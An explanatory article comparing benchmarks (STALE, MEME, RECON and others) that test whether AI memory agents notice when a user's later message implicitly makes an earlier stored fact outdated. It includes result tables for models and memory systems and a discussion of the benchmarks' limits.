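In StaleBench and FactConsolidation, each new statement is about the fact that changed. But Maya's June message isn't about her bicycle, so matching names or keys can't show that the cycling record is now doubtful. An agent needs some knowledge of the world to work that out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents can.

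In their main example, a user enjoys biking to work every day and asks for gear recommendations. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant shouldn't plan next week's commute around the bike.

Chao and colleagues define an implicit conflict by two conditions. Let $m_o$ be the old message, $m_n$ the new one, and $v_o(a)$ the value that the old message supports for some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they commute. The first condition is that the new message, together with general knowledge of the world $\mathcal{K}$, implies that the old value no longer holds:

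$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

The second is that no message after the old one, including the new one, explicitly withdraws that value:

$$\forall m_j \in \{m_{o+1}, \ldots, m_n\}:\ \neg\,\mathrm{ExplicitInv}(m_j, v_o(a))$$

"I no longer cycle" would be an explicit withdrawal, and so would "actually, I drive now".

In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute means another may no longer hold, as with the broken leg and the commute. Maya's move and her cycling would also be a Type II conflict.

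### Three questions about a bicycle

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type, with three questions per scenario. One language model invented a person and wrote an early message about one of 104 attributes. Another, GPT-5.2, wrote a later message that undermines the first and checked that the pair met the conditions. Members of the research team then reviewed every pair. A program placed the two messages in separate conversations among unrelated chats, for a total of 50 sessions and about 152,000 tokens. Because some changes are temporary, such as a broken leg, the program also chose a date for the questions on which the change should still matter.

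For Maya's cycling in June, the three questions could be:

| Type of question | Question | What a good answer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ("state resolution") | Based on the conversation history, does Maya still cycle to work? | Recognises that she may not |
| Presupposing ("premise resistance") | Since Maya cycles to work every day, can you plan her bike maintenance? | Challenges the assumption or mentions the move |
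| Request for help ("implicit policy adaptation") | I have to be in the office by nine tomorrow. How should I get there? | Plans a journey from York |

The second question must not mention York, and the third must not mention York or the bicycle, so that the wording doesn't reveal the change.

### Models notice changes but don't act on them

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, and the others come from the paper. CUPMem is the team's own prototype.

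| System | Overall | Direct, Type I | Direct, Type II | Presupposing, Type I | Presupposing, Type II | Help, Type I | Help, Type II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
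| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| A-MEM | 5.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Nearly every model did worst on the presupposing questions. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the Type I changes, but when the question assumed the old fact was still true, it challenged that assumption only 30% of the time. Type II conflicts were also harder than Type I conflicts. Gemini averaged 46% on Type II and 64% on Type I.

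All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with that model's 8.7%, not with Gemini. Of the existing systems, only LightMem scored higher. GPT-4o-mini had an advantage, though, because the team removed some unrelated sessions to fit the history into its context window and kept the two that mattered.

LightMem often found the relevant memories but failed to use them. When a new session arrived, its search for related memories found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem decided that only 3.3% of those needed updating. The store therefore kept both the old and new memories. For requests for help, the search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but even with that evidence, 78.6% of the answers failed.

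In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered the direct question correctly. But when a question presupposed that the user still lived in Seattle, LightMem ranked the old memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and it recommended Seattle neighbourhood resources.

### CUPMem

CUPMem makes the decision when the new message arrives. It sorts memories into a fixed set of slots in ten areas of life, such as "current base location" under location and "current commute mode" under transport. Some slots normally hold one current value and others can hold several. Each new session goes through four steps:

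1. A language model extracts changes in the user's situation and assigns each to a slot.
2. The program adds the new value to that slot, or uses it to refine or replace an old one.
3. It gathers other memories that the change might affect. These come from the areas the message touches, from areas the model predicts will also change, and from a limited search of the whole store.
4. The model decides whether each of these memories is still current, stale, replaced or unknown.

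Stale memories stay in the store as history. When a question arrives, the program identifies what the question presupposes and prevents the reader from treating a stale or unknown value as current.

Step 3 could connect Maya's move to her bicycle. In June, the model should predict that a new home may change how she commutes, and so include the cycling memory. The right choice is then "unknown", which has no equivalent in Mem0 or ERASE. The outcome in July is less certain, because none of the four decisions restores a retired memory. If the model had marked the cycling memory stale in June, that memory would stay retired unless the model inferred again that she cycles.

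CUPMem scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, up from 8.7%, but more than four-fifths of the gain came from the direct and presupposing questions. It scored 32% and 43% on requests for help, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

Chao and colleagues call CUPMem a targeted prototype and acknowledge that its fixed slots limit what it can track. They also designed the test, although they built the slots separately from the list of attributes used to write the scenarios. STALE covers only single changes, so it doesn't test cases like Maya's move and return, which involve two.

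### Newer models

Two later studies tested newer models along with their own methods for catching outdated memories. The method in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) checks the answer after the model drafts it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the Type II scenarios into episodes in which an agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared information, and the agent returns. Its method checks the returning agent's memories before the agent can use them.

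| Study | Model | Scenarios | Comparison | With the study's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and He | Claude Sonnet 5 | All 400 | 39.5% | 73.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Type II | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Type II | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Type II | 26.9% | 54.4% |

The comparison score for Sonnet 5, 39.5%, comes from the same model answering from about 5,700 tokens of search results, not the whole history. For the other models, the comparison is the best of the five other methods tested. Gemini 3 Flash scored far higher on Type II than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the original test, but the set-ups differ too much to attribute the gap to the model alone. Neither study tested models as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, which might do considerably better.

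Sun and He also found that requests for help are difficult partly because an answer can depend on an old belief without mentioning it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may include only places in Seattle without saying that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it found them in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to presupposing ones, but in only 38% of answers to requests for help. Their method therefore starts from the changes in the user's life and checks the draft against each one.

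Xiong and colleagues reran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 episodes. It scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for their own method, and passed 75% of the requests for help. The original study's weak result on those requests may therefore be due in large part to its use of GPT-4o-mini. CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as their method.

### MEME: when the user has stated the connection

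*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the task easier in one respect, because the user says in advance that one fact depends on another. It classifies memory tasks by whether they involve one entity or several, and whether the facts change. Its six tasks include recalling one fact exactly, listing every value a fact has had, and not reporting a fact after the user has asked the agent to remove it.

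Cascade and Absence combine several entities with change. If $v_i^*$ is the new value of the fact that changed, the correct answer for a fact $v$ that depends on it is:

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(v_i^*) & \text{if the user gave a rule } \phi_v \quad \text{(Cascade)} \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if not} \quad \text{(Absence)} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Maya says in January that she cycles to work but will take the train if she ever moves to York. After she moves there in June, the answer to "How does Maya get to work?" is "by train". This is an example of Cascade. If she had said only that her commute depends on where she lives, the answer would be "uncertain", which is an example of Absence.

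The benchmark has 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each and 694 questions, with made-up names so that models can't answer from what they learned in training. Cascade and Absence answers count only if the system also gave the right answer before the change. GPT-4.1-mini did all the language-model work except in the last row of the table, which gives the percentage of correct answers:

| System | Exact recall | Listing past values | Cascade | Absence |
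| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 100 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 96 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 67 | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MD-flat, an agent editing one file | 94 | 77 | 5 | 5 |
| Karpathy Wiki, an agent writing articles | 11 | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole transcript | 100 | 69 | 3 | 4 |
| Whole transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 58 | 5 | 35 |

Graphiti and the wiki failed at exact recall too, so their scores are weak evidence about dependencies in particular. The other systems did much better at exact recall than at dependencies. BM25, for example, recalled every exact fact but almost never worked out the consequence of a change.

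Sometimes the search missed the change, and sometimes the reader received it and still gave the old value. Better instructions for storing and searching, deeper searches, a stronger reader and removing the unrelated chats all improved Cascade results little. The standard answer prompt may explain part of the Absence result, since it calls for only a value, which does little to encourage the answer "uncertain". When Jung and colleagues used a prompt that guided the reader through the dependency, embedding search's score rose to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence, but its exact recall fell from 95% to 55%.

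The best remedy was to have Claude Opus 4.7 maintain MD-flat's file. Over 20 episodes, this raised Cascade from 0% to 32% and Absence from 7% to 59%. Opus noted what each value depended on. For Maya, it might write "Cycles to work (depends on living in Leeds)". When a value changed, Opus looked for the entries that depended on that value and rewrote them, so a later search found the new value directly. Opus made almost no difference in Mem0 and Graphiti, where extraction removed the wording about dependencies.

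This cost about $4.54 per episode, roughly 70 times as much as with GPT-4.1-mini. It also lowered exact recall from 95% to 60% and the listing of past values from 70% to 20%. The rewriting that kept current values correct seems to have lost some of the old ones.

MEME doesn't test whether a system can infer the dependency. Maya never said that her commute depends on her address, so her case is closer to those in STALE.

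### RECON: what survives when evidence falls

A belief can also rest on more than one piece of evidence. Suppose Maya's agent has two reasons to believe she cycles to work: she said so in January, and her employer gave her a bicycle parking permit in May. If the January message turned out to be from her sister, the permit would still support the belief. An agent that discards everything connected to a withdrawn message would lose a true belief.

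*RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests this with 24 invented case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. One of its six tasks is to identify which conclusions still hold after a piece of evidence, such as a contaminated sample, is withdrawn. A program generated the links between evidence and conclusions before a language model wrote the text, so the correct answers don't depend on a model's judgement.

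Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall accuracy, at 22.4%. A model that received the underlying links instead of the written case reached 54.6%, so finding the right evidence is only part of the difficulty. On the withdrawal task, which was scored with partial credit, the four memory systems earned between 0.49 and 0.71 out of 1, and the best model reading the whole file earned 0.36. The memory systems' advantage was limited to this task, since none had an overall accuracy above 15.1%.

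Some of the official answers are open to dispute. Three people answered each of 200 questions, and the majority agreed with the official answer on 86.3% of them. They flagged 13.2% of the questions as ambiguous, most often in this task and in one about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

### How sure should the agent be?

In another of STALE's examples, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland. The user later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. Chao and colleagues conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday or looking after a parent's house.

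Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of comparable users moved to the desert in the meantime and 10% only visited, and that a resident is ten times as likely as a visitor to mention a scorpion in a boot. Then the chance that this user has moved is:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 10}{0.02 \times 10 + 0.10 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

A move is the likelier explanation, but it isn't implied in the sense that STALE's first condition requires. The broken leg almost certainly stops the user from cycling for a while, but it doesn't show that they have given it up.

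The agent could replace Portland with somewhere in the desert, keep Portland but mark it as doubtful, or ask the user. Replacing it outright is hard to justify at 67%. Marking it as doubtful has little downside, and the agent can then ask when a later request depends on it. For example, it should check before sending a parcel, but it doesn't need to know where the user lives to help with a spreadsheet.

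STALE's marking partly allows for this. An answer to a direct question passes if it recognises that the old belief is "possibly" no longer valid. A response to a request for help passes only if it follows the new situation, and fails if it is too generic or vague, so a reasonable reply such as "Are you still in Portland?" might fail. MEME's Absence task instead requires the agent to answer "uncertain". An agent that recorded in June that Maya no longer cycles could pass all three STALE questions, but its answer of "no" would be wrong under Absence.

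The reviewers removed pairs that relied on "loose logical association" or in which the new message was too weak. They might have removed Maya's case, since she could have changed jobs when she moved. At least one member of the research team reviewed each scenario, and the team discussed unclear cases and rechecked a random sample. The paper doesn't report how often independent reviewers agreed that the old belief was out of date.

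Chao and colleagues report 95.8% agreement between people and the automatic judge. Both marked 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 by the same rules, and they reached the same verdict on 230. The judge wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected eight, seven of which were responses to requests for help. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rules as people do and slightly understates scores on requests for help, but the comparison didn't test whether the scorpion proves a move.

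A more serious gap in STALE is that every scenario contains a real conflict. A system that treated every old memory as unreliable could pass all the direct and presupposing questions, fail every request for help, and still score 67%, almost the same as CUPMem. To detect this, the benchmark would need scenarios in which the old belief is still true after the later message.

Sun and He ran such a check on 237 examples without a conflict. Their method wrongly marked a belief as outdated in at most 5% of examples in any category, but it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question to the user. Three language-model judges rated 56% to 94% of those questions unnecessary. A version that corrected answers but added no questions rewrote only 3% of the answers, and its STALE score was just 1.3 points lower, so constant questions would annoy Maya for very little benefit.

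Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, add a separate state, "needs verification", for doubtful memories. When a new message replaces a memory, the program follows links to the memories that relied on it and marks them for checking. The design builds on truth maintenance systems, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion in AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s. In a test with 300 questions, turning off the marking step raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, too small a difference to rule out chance. The test also supplied the links, whereas in Maya's case the agent would first have to work out that her cycling depends on where she lives.

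To ask about a conflict, the agent must also still have both sides of it. If it has deleted the cycling record, it has no reason to ask Maya about her bicycle. In the tests in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Letta kept the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1% and A-MEM in 47.0%.
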